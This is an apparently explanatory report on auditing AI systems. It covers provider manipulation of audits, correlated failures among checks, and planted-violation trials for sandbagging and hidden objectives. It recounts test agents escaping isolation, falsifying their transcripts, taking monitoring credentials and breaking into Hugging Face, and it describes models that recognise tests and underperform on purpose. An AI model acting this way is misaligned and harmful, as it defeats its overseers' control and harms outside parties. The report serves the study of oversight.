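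The second source may lack information the auditor needs. For example, the public site may show people's names but not their gender. In the simulation, the auditor guessed gender from the last letter of French first names, which was right 94.2% of the time. Wrong guesses produce some disagreement between the sources even if the platform is honest, so the auditor sets an alarm level that an honest platform would exceed only 5% of the time. When the auditor used 127 of 750 queries to compare the sources, it detected the 32% manipulation 70% of the time. Using more queries for comparison improved detection but left fewer for measuring fairness.

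The auditor must test the accuracy of the guesses without the platform's help. Otherwise, the platform can make the guesses seem less accurate than they are, and the auditor will blame the disagreements on bad guesses. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform with this influence can reduce the auditor's chance of detecting manipulation to the false-alarm rate, however many queries the auditor makes.

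An earlier theorem in the same work shows that if public data are good enough to verify every answer from the audit interface, the regulator can use those data instead. In one simulation, an auditor calculated creators' earnings on a video site from the public figures for each video and got the same result as the audit interface. It follows that a regulator who needs the interface can't fully verify it. The approach is most useful when public data are too poor or too slow to collect for a whole audit but good enough for spot checks.

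The disguised auditor now has to assume that the platform treats them like any other customer. Auditors can make this more likely by using many accounts and network addresses and behaving like ordinary users, and they can test it by asking real customers for the answers they received. Such comparisons have found discrepancies, for example between TikTok's official interface for researchers and its public site during the 2024 European elections. A discrepancy could be an honest error, but the auditor would still know not to rely on the official data.

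### Hiding the queries that count

Godinot and colleagues (2026) let the provider know that an audit is happening but hide which answers the auditor will use. The procedure has three steps:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate queries, and the provider answers all of them.
2. The auditor secretly chooses a random subset and retrieves only those answers.
3. The auditor calculates the gap from the subset and passes or fails the provider.

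The second step uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval. In essence, the auditor sends an encrypted 1 for the query whose answer it wants and an encrypted 0 for every other candidate query. The provider multiplies each answer by its encrypted number and adds up the results, which it cannot read. The auditor then decrypts the total to get the answer it wanted.

At the start, the provider also supplies a cryptographic fingerprint of all its answers so it can't change them during retrieval. Retrieving one answer took less than four seconds, even when the stored answers took up 8 gigabytes.

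Suppose the bank with the 11-point gap must answer 2,000 candidate queries, and the auditor will secretly use a random 400 of them. Both sets contain equal numbers from each group. To bring the gap across all 2,000 down to the 10-point tolerance, the bank has to change 10 answers instead of two. This is still 0.5% of its answers, so a canary is no more likely to reveal a change. But with only 10 changes, the bank would fail about half the time, because the gap in the random subset is about as likely to be above 10 points as below. If approval rates are near 50%, the bank would need to change about 48 answers to pass 80% of the time. An auditor using 50 canaries would then catch it 70% of the time instead of 22%.

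Godinot and colleagues prove that their formula always gives enough changes, but it is conservative and gives 183 in this example. They used it to estimate detection rates on real data, assuming the provider wanted to hide half of its original gap. These are some of their results with 50 canaries, when the provider had a 20% chance of recognising each one.

| Decision and groups | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden queries | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden queries |
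|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 2.8% | 5.6% | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 0.6% | 1.1% | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.04% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The share of changed answers doubles because the formula requires a safety margin so large that the provider removes the whole gap instead of half of it. A provider that calculated the margin more precisely, or accepted a higher risk of failing, would change fewer answers and be harder to catch. In the hate speech data, the original gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates, so even hidden queries helped little.

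This audit replaces trust in the provider with three premises. The first is that the encryption is secure, which outside experts can examine. The second is that the candidate queries represent real use. The provider knows the whole candidate set, so it could answer those queries fairly and still treat other customers unfairly. An auditor can compare the candidates with public data, but may need the provider's own records to know what its customers are like.

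The third premise is that the auditor knows the true answers to the canaries. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting these answers from independent people or from the provider's public interface. If the auditor uses the public interface, the audit depends on the provider not having recognised the auditor there, as does a comparison of two sources.

### What carries over to language models

The mathematics of changed answers applies whenever the auditor can calculate how much one answer could change the result, even if the answers aren't yes-or-no decisions. For example, if an auditor scores 400 of a language model's replies from 0 to 10 and reports the average, changing one reply could move the average by at most 0.025.

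Hidden queries would also work for a fixed list of prompts. They are less suitable for red teams, because the provider has to answer every candidate query before the auditor sees any reply, so the team could not adapt its questions to earlier answers. The provider could encrypt the whole computation instead, but this would take a great deal of computation for a large model. Hiding the queries from the provider also doesn't prevent the model itself from recognising them as tests.

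The 2024 theorem about flexible models covers only yes-or-no predictions, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to language models. A provider can train a language model to give particular replies to particular prompts while changing little else, so an auditor who has seen some replies can rule out very little about the others.

Prior knowledge helps when the auditor can check the answers, as with problems in mathematics or programming, but it is much less useful in tests of dangerous behaviour. If the correct response to a harmful request is to refuse, a provider that falsifies the results will send refusals, which will match the auditor's expected answers. This resembles the case in which the auditor's correct answers are already fair and the chance of detection is zero.

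Comparing the replies auditors get with the replies customers get is more promising, because an auditor can buy access to most commercial models as a customer. Language models often give different replies to the same prompt, so the auditor has to compare many replies from each source instead of looking for a single mismatch. The auditor must also know that customers and auditors are supposed to get the same model with the same safeguards. This comparison isn't possible before release, when there are no customers.

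*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how an auditor can accumulate evidence from varying replies. Providers charge customers by the token, so they can profit by reporting too many. The auditor sends random prompts one at a time and updates a measure of the evidence against the provider after each reply. The audit stops when this measure exceeds 20 or after 100 prompts. The method guarantees that an honest provider has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, even though the auditor checks after every reply. In simulations with honest providers, false alarms were much rarer.

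Yan and Zhang's assumption that a provider must keep giving the same answers is hard to justify for language models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined providers' contracts and announcements and found no obligation to tell an auditor when a model changes. Providers that announce a change do so on their websites, not in the model's replies. In the two cases that could be checked, the provider had not kept to its own notice period.

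The same work tested models from five providers over 13 months for a bias towards elite education when the models judged business pitches, and found it in all 16 runs. Individual audit results still eventually stopped describing the models they came from, though this took longer than the providers' notice periods of weeks to months. An auditor can repeat some of the original queries to see whether the model has changed. If the replies differ, the auditor has to measure the property again, because the original estimate describes a model that customers may no longer be using.

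## Independent checks and shared causes of failure

An auditor who doubts one source of evidence can look for another, for example by comparing the answers a provider gives auditors with those it gives customers. But the second source helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Engineers call it a "common-cause failure" when a single fault disables several safeguards at once, such as when a flood ruins a power station's main pump and the backup beside it.

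### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of violations. If they miss them for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 1%. But suppose 30% of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as an activity log that both checks rely on and that leaves out certain actions. Both checks then miss the same 3% of violations (30% of 10%). Each also misses another 7% for unrelated reasons, and these misses overlap in about 0.5% of violations (7% of 7%). Together the two checks miss about 3.5% of violations, over three times as many as if they were independent.

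In general, if each check misses a share q of violations, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, the share that n checks all miss is roughly

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

Engineers call β the beta factor. In the example, a third check of the same kind would lower the miss rate only from 3.5% to about 3.03%, and adding more would never bring it below 3%.

A less accurate second check could catch more of the violations the original check misses than a more accurate one would, if its failures are independent of the original's. For example, if the original check misses 10% of violations and an independent second check misses 25%, only 2.5% would go undetected by both. An auditor choosing a second check should therefore consider what could make it fail, as well as how often it fails.

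The formula also assumes that violations occur independently of the checks. A deceptive model that knew which actions the log leaves out could restrict its violations to those actions, and both checks would miss every violation. A beta factor estimated from accidental faults may be far too low for a model that looks for gaps in the checks.

### The Hubble mirror

After NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990, astronomers found they could not focus it properly. *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (NASA, 1990) traces the fault to the main mirror, which the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished into the wrong shape. The error was ten times larger than the specification allowed.

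Technicians polish a telescope mirror in cycles, using reflected light to find where its shape is wrong and then polishing those places. For Hubble, they used a reflective null corrector, a device made of two small mirrors and a lens, as a template for the correct shape. The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of position, and nobody at Perkin-Elmer verified the device's dimensions after assembling it. The technicians then polished the mirror until it matched the faulty device.

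Perkin-Elmer planned to verify the finished mirror with the same device used to shape it, and NASA accepted the plan. The mirror passed because the device's error, which had given the mirror the wrong shape, also made that shape look right. Repeating the test, however carefully, would have given the same result.

Two other instruments showed the error. One, which mimicked the reflection from a perfect mirror, revealed a fault in the null corrector. Perkin-Elmer used the other, a null corrector made only of lenses, to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. People at the company discounted both readings because they thought the instruments were flawed. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the investigation's chairman said senior staff had blamed faulty test equipment.

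They may have trusted the reflective null corrector because it was the only test they considered precise enough to certify the mirror. But an instrument that was wrong by up to three times the tolerance, though too imprecise to certify the mirror, could still have detected an error ten times the tolerance. NASA's investigators found that the project had considered and rejected some simple tests for large errors, at a time of great concern about costs and deadlines.

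The contrary readings worried some people in the division that made the mirror, but Perkin-Elmer's design scientists and NASA's managers testified that they had never heard of the readings. An auditor can reduce the risk that such readings are ignored by deciding before the tests who will investigate a disagreement, and by requiring evidence that an instrument is faulty before anyone dismisses its reading.

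### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tried to create independence by having several teams write the same program, an approach first proposed in 1978 and called N-version programming. They hope that different teams will make different mistakes, so that if one of three programs gives a wrong answer, the other two will outvote it (*Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026).

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification without working together. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all of them on a million inputs meant to represent real use. The individual programs were very reliable, and six never failed.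 But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

The experiment covered one program written by students, so the figure of ten won't apply everywhere. But people who never speak to each other can easily make the same mistake, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all violations are blatant and half are subtle, and that two auditors each miss 1% of the blatant ones and 19% of the subtle ones. Each misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both will miss

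(0.01² + 0.19²)/2 = 1.8%

of violations, nearly twice the 1% that the overall rates suggest. Neither auditor has influenced the other, and they have no faulty instrument in common.

An engineer who multiplies small failure rates can also claim far more reliability than anyone could verify. If two programs fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, they will fail together once in 10 billion hours, far too rarely to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems this reliable, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak. Similarly, an auditor with five checks that each miss 10% of violations could claim to miss only one in 100,000, but nearly all the support for that claim would come from assuming independence.

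Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, so people have begun to experiment with the idea again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Measurements from outside the official test

Regulators have sometimes relied for years on a test whose central assumption was false, until someone measured the same thing in a different way. US regulators approved cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory on a fixed schedule of speeds, assuming that a car with low emissions on the rollers would also have reasonably low emissions on the road.

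In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put portable exhaust analysers in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the analysers were probably not reading too high.

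These results did not show why the Volkswagens were dirtier on the road, and for more than a year the company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In September 2015 it admitted that software in the cars detected the laboratory test and fully turned on the emissions controls only during the test. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test on all of them without finding the violation, because the software would have detected each test.

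A violator may also know when a regulator is measuring. Under the US Clean Air Act, many official monitors measured airborne particles only once every six days, on dates published in advance. Their readings represent the air people breathe only if unmonitored days are similar. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements that also covered unmonitored days and found that particle levels around the monitors were about 1.6% higher on those days. A six-day cycle moves through all the days of the week, so quieter weekends can't explain the gap.

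The gap was larger when pollution was high and a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. These reductions could make the readings unrepresentative without anyone tampering with a monitor. More ground monitors on the same dates would have given a more precise estimate of pollution on those dates, not of pollution overall. Satellites measure particles near the ground less directly, but they could reveal the gap because their measurements didn't depend on the monitoring schedule.

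In the Indian state of Gujarat, the weak point was the auditors. Industrial plants there had to submit pollution audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator on 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

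- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

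The researchers changed everything at once, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from each change. The repeated measurements were still essential, because without them a reader would have seen that the new auditors reported more violations but could not have known which group was right.

### Shared causes in AI audits

A developer's tests can fail together if they all rely on the same assumption. DeepMind's eleven awareness tests, for example, all relied on the model trying to succeed. An auditor could find shared assumptions by listing what would make each check wrong and seeing which causes appear more than once. The auditor might list "the model recognises the test" for every staged scenario, and "the log is incomplete" for both the scenarios and a review of ordinary work.

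Judge models can also share blind spots. If two judges each miss a share q of violations, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both will miss

q² + ρq(1 − q).

If each judge misses 10% of violations and the correlation is 0.21, the average Hossain and colleagues found, both judges will miss about 2.9% of violations, instead of the 1% expected from independent judges. The figure could be higher for judges from the same family. Choosing a judge from another developer may help, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because developers train their models on much of the same text. A better safeguard is to have people read a random sample of the records that both judges cleared. People who read only the records on which the judges disagree will never see a mistake that both judges made.

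If a developer hires three firms to audit the same model, the same incentive may affect all three reports, since each firm may want to be hired again. The Gujarat experiment suggests that paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random would help. But engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney again, and nobody can measure a model's tendency to deceive that directly. A reviewer who repeated an AI auditor's tests could find invented or badly recorded results, but would still share the auditor's assumptions about what the tests mean.

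### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research later investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored, often because their assigned tasks were impossible.

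OpenAI ran the agents in separate environments but let them all install software through one internal server. The agents used this server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, so a single weakness undermined their isolation from both each other and the outside world.

OpenAI's technical report and the disclosure that Hugging Face published at the time establish the order of events.

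| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI investigates a security alert and traces it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that the internal server has been compromised and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
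| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

Hugging Face noticed the breach first, although OpenAI had noticed earlier misbehaviour inside its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company had detected the intrusion and responded to it before it knew which model was responsible. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents last acted on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

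OpenAI connected the two investigations when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's internal server and the same outside account that the agents had used to store files. Each company had found these details in its own records, so the match was strong evidence that they were investigating the same incident.

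This sequence has fewer independent sources than it seems to. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, also describes how OpenAI learned of its responsibility, but he worked from a talk by OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues cannot confirm when the company noticed, because OpenAI's own investigation was outside their agreed scope. The best independent evidence is Hugging Face's announcement, published three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI also had little reason to invent a sequence in which another company noticed first.

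Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. As with Hubble, people had seen the contrary evidence, but it didn't change the important decisions. OpenAI concedes that its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

The outside investigators also risked sharing a cause of failure with the system they were investigating, because they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They did so because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that the model had misled them. They found no specific lies, but it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging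 Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. The investigators asked another analysis agent for a follow-up review, and it suggested that the original analysis might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, and some agents had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. To check whether the collection was complete, the team took 100 random messages from the message board and tried to find the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The team did not have to trust OpenAI's selection of transcripts for this check, but OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

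METR took no payment for the work, but its team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI model access for free. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that investigators should have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

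Hugging Face's own analysis was more independent, partly by accident, because its staff examined their own records with a model that had taken no part in the attack. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code. They then used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that they could run on their own computers.

Formulas for how many runs an auditor needs also assume that the runs are independent, but in this breach the agents copied one another's methods. By the formula for correlated judges, 1,200 runs with an average correlation of 0.01 provide about as much information as 92 independent runs. An auditor estimating how often an agent acting alone would attack another company therefore can't treat the 700 attackers' decisions as independent.

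OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, so that agents would have to defeat all of them. Controls will be hard to keep independent where one administrator's credentials can change several of them. On 19 July the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, the same kind of system the company relied on to detect them.

### Audits that assume less

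Auditors can't remove every shared assumption, but they can state which ones remain. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit of a developer can justify. At higher levels, auditors get more access, rely less on the company's statements and take more precautions against deception.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors still assume | Estimated cost |
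|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks, with access mainly through the model's ordinary interface | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | The company is not actively deceiving them, and the areas they sample are representative | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
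| 4 | Continuous, with checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | No evasion method exists that well-funded designers have failed to foresee | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new cyberattacks. The report could be true even if the company had a more dangerous model that it never mentioned. At level 2, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not determined fraud.

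Level 3 would address the incentive that distorted the Gujarat audits, because someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. At level 4, the auditors would presume that the company might deceive them. Several independently selected teams "with no shared dependencies" would verify its claims separately, and employees would receive rewards for reporting hidden computing. Auditors would also account for the company's computing power, so that it could not secretly train a model on uncounted machines.

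Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought the necessary methods might be ready in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company instead of one product. The Hugging Face breach supports this, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products could have been accurate about all of them and still missed that model.

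The investigation of the breach doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels. The team took no fee and saw the agents' unedited reasoning, but it spent only six days at OpenAI and worked with data the company provided. A single number wouldn't show this mixture, so readers also need to know which assumptions the auditors made about each piece of evidence.

Even with unlimited money, it would be difficult to arrange teams with no shared dependencies. Separate teams might still inspect the same chips, use the same encryption and learn their methods from the same small group of experts. Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown flaws in well-studied encryption could defeat even a level 4 audit.

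The levels also deal mainly with deception by the developer. Auditors at level 4 could establish that a developer had disclosed every model and reported every test honestly. But if a model had recognised those tests and behaved well because it was being tested, all the teams could correctly verify the same misleading results.

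## Measuring an auditor with planted violations

Several teams of auditors can reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement doesn't show how often this happens. One way to find out is to give auditors systems with known violations and count how many of the violations they find. This measures an audit's power, which auditors otherwise have to guess.

### Error seeding

Software engineers use error seeding to estimate how many faults remain in a program. Suppose an engineer secretly adds 20 faults to a program, and testers find 15 of them along with 6 faults that nobody planted. The testers found 75% of the planted faults. If they also found 75% of the unplanted ones, there were 6/0.75 = 8 of those, and 2 remain.

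In general, suppose testers find s of S planted faults and u unplanted ones, and each unplanted fault is r times as likely to be found as a planted one. The estimated number of unplanted faults is then

u / (r × s/S).

The estimate of 8 assumes that r is 1. If unplanted faults are half as easy to find as planted ones, the estimate is 16, and ten faults remain instead of two. The testers can't calculate r from their results because they don't know how many unplanted faults they missed. In this example, s/S could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Planting more faults would narrow that range but would not help estimate r.

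Safety auditors often find no violations. The formula then gives an estimate of zero for any value of r, but planted violations can still be used to calculate how much a pass lowers the chance of a violation. If that chance is 10% before the audit and safe systems always pass, a pass from an auditor who catches 75% of violations lowers it to 2.7%. If the 75% was measured on planted violations and real ones are half as easy to find, a pass lowers it only to 6.5%.

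### Trials with human auditors

AI researchers plant violations by training a model to misbehave in a known way. They call the result a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of other species. In an auditing game, researchers give the model to auditors who don't know what it was trained to do.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The extra access probably helped, but with one model and four teams, differences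 in skill or luck could also explain the result.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also tested whether auditors would wrongly flag benign models. A red team trained two models, Cedar and Oak, to underperform on some tests unless a secret trigger was present. The red team could prove that the models had the hidden ability by supplying the trigger. It also prepared three benign models and gave two of them odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

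A blue team of three or four people then estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. The team had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, and another 80 with training allowed.

| Model | What it did | Blue team's estimate without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one kind of test | 93% | 49% |
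| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly before training them and two afterward. It first concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Training showed that it was wrong about Cedar, but the team also became less suspicious of Oak. It had run out of time to train Oak on the kind of test where Oak underperformed. Later analysis suggests that this training would probably have revealed the underperformance.

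A trial without benign models would have missed much of this failure. An auditor who accused all five models would have caught both sandbaggers, for a power of 100%, without distinguishing them from the benign models. In the first phase, the blue team accused one of the two sandbaggers and all three benign models, so an accusation was, if anything, weak evidence that a model was benign. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to give a reliable detection rate.

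Anthropic got a better result from an easier test of the methods it uses to audit its models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company but did not train them to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models. An audit that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, so the trial leaves the detection rate very uncertain, even for saboteurs that don't hide.

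### Automated auditors

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, but researchers can restart an automated auditor as often as they like. *AuditBench* is a collection of 56 models, with four versions for each of 14 planted behaviours. These hidden behaviours include flattering the user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues built an auditing agent from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a judge model marked any guess as correct.

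The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied passages for the audited model to continue.

Some tools produced useful evidence without helping the agent. It never used a simpler version of the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The agent's success rate fell to 30.9% in runs where it could read summaries of tests by Petri, the program AISI adapted for its simulations of research work. This was partly because the agent spent its time on Petri's leads instead of exploring for itself.

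However, the summaries helped it find some behaviours. It detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri. But for a behaviour in which the model withheld information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 to 37. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to which violations an auditor tends to miss.

The way the researchers planted a behaviour also made a large difference to the agent's success rate. They trained half of the models on fictional documents describing the behaviour and the other half on conversations that demonstrated it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. Both combinations used the same 14 behaviours, so the relative ease of finding an unplanted violation,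 r, depends on which planted version an auditor compares it with.

These percentages also don't measure the power of an ordinary audit, because the agent was told to identify a planted behaviour and so knew there was one to find. An auditor of a new model has to decide whether there is anything to report, and would raise many false alarms if it reported ten guesses every time. *AuditBench* contains no benign models, so it can't be used to count false alarms.

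Researchers can also test automated auditors on failures that nobody planted. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce four steps of the misbehaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. One copy of GLM-5.2 designed scenarios, another copy acted in them, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the results. The auditor elicited all four steps. One step took far more attempts than the others and used most of the compute, so an auditor with a small compute budget might have missed it.

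A failure that has already happened is realistic, but the auditor in this trial knew what behaviour to look for. Failures that people have already found may also be easier to detect than those still unknown.

### How closely planted violations resemble real ones

Training a model to have one fault can give it others. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes models from an earlier project that follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The earlier researchers had trained some of these models to answer only yes or no, and when someone asked one to explain its decision, it gave no reasons. An auditor might fail to find the rule because the training had damaged the model's ability to answer, whereas a model in ordinary use that followed a similar rule could probably still hold a conversation.

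Wang and colleagues examined 80 of these models. On average, the models' scores for general conversation were 86% of the original model's. Scores improved when the models were retrained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, instead of being trained only to imitate the right ones. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 11 earlier projects. Every research team had measured the planted behaviour, but none had fully reported how well its models could still converse.

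To make a planted model more natural, they recommend averaging its weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where W₀ is the original set of weights, W₁ is the set after training, and q is between 0 and 1. A smaller q keeps more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behaviour. If q is too small, there may be no violation left to find.

Unnatural training can bias a trial in either direction. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small part of a model's internal workings, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop across more of the model. But Wang and colleagues found that damage from training can make a behaviour harder to find. Across 19 models with planted behaviours, a tool that translates a model's intermediate computations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general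 knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Without checking the model, an organiser may not know whether a trial overstates or understates the auditor's power.

An auditor's expectations also affect the result. The blue team in the sandbagging game knew that some of its models might be sandbagging, and it came to suspect nearly all of them. In routine work, an auditor who has examined many safe models might dismiss evidence that the blue team found suspicious. A more realistic trial would mix unlabeled planted models into the auditor's ordinary cases.

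Planted models may also resist auditors less skilfully than a model with its own reasons to hide. Many of the *AuditBench* models readily confessed their hidden behaviours until the researchers trained them not to. This training taught the models to withhold certain answers, a more limited skill than working out what an auditor is looking for and planning around it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* notes that a model that plans its sandbagging might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could reveal the plan, or harder, because it could adapt to the auditor's methods. Anthropic's earlier work on detecting planted deception left open whether the same techniques would help with models that became deceptive naturally.

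### What a failed trial can show

A trial with unrealistic planted violations can still be informative. If the planted violations are at least as easy to find as real ones, r is at most 1, and the auditor's success rate on the planted violations is an upper limit on its power against real ones. For example, an auditor that misses half of the planted violations will miss at least half of the real ones.

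For example, if Anthropic's auditors had missed models that made no effort to conceal sabotage, the company would have had a strong reason to distrust its audits. The auditors caught those models, which removes that reason but is little evidence that they would catch models that hide their sabotage. This matters because developers already use such trials to support safety claims. METR lists results from model organisms among the evidence it considered in reviewing Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report.

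The sandbagging game is harder to interpret because the red team was trying to defeat the blue team. The result is a serious warning about a developer who deliberately trains a model to fool evaluators. But if training accidentally causes a model to sandbag, that model may be easier to catch than Cedar or Oak, so the blue team's failure doesn't show that it would miss such a model.

The limit also applies only to the auditor in the trial. The *AuditBench* agent missed about half of the behaviours even in the easiest versions, but it used a small model and could write only 25,000 tokens before it had to guess. A stronger auditor with more time might do better.

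### Testing the auditor alongside the model

Planted violations measure an auditor before or after an audit. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the auditor's ability to find failures during the audit. The method is for auditors who choose each case based on earlier results and stop whenever they think they have seen enough, often after only 10 to 50 cases. Ordinary significance tests do not allow this, because someone who keeps checking a P value will eventually get a significant result even if there is nothing to find.

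Zhou and colleagues test two hypotheses at once:

- **The model's hypothesis:** the system has an average score of at least g on every group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs.
- **The auditor's hypothesis:** within a budget of m cases, the auditor's strategy will settle on groups of inputs where the system's average score is below g.

The system has a weak spot if the data refute the model's hypothesis, and it has passed this particular audit if they refute the auditor's.

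The test works like a series of bets. Suppose g is 90%, and the auditor bets a starting sum of $1 that the system is right only 70% of the time on the inputs they choose. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the system is really right 90% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1,

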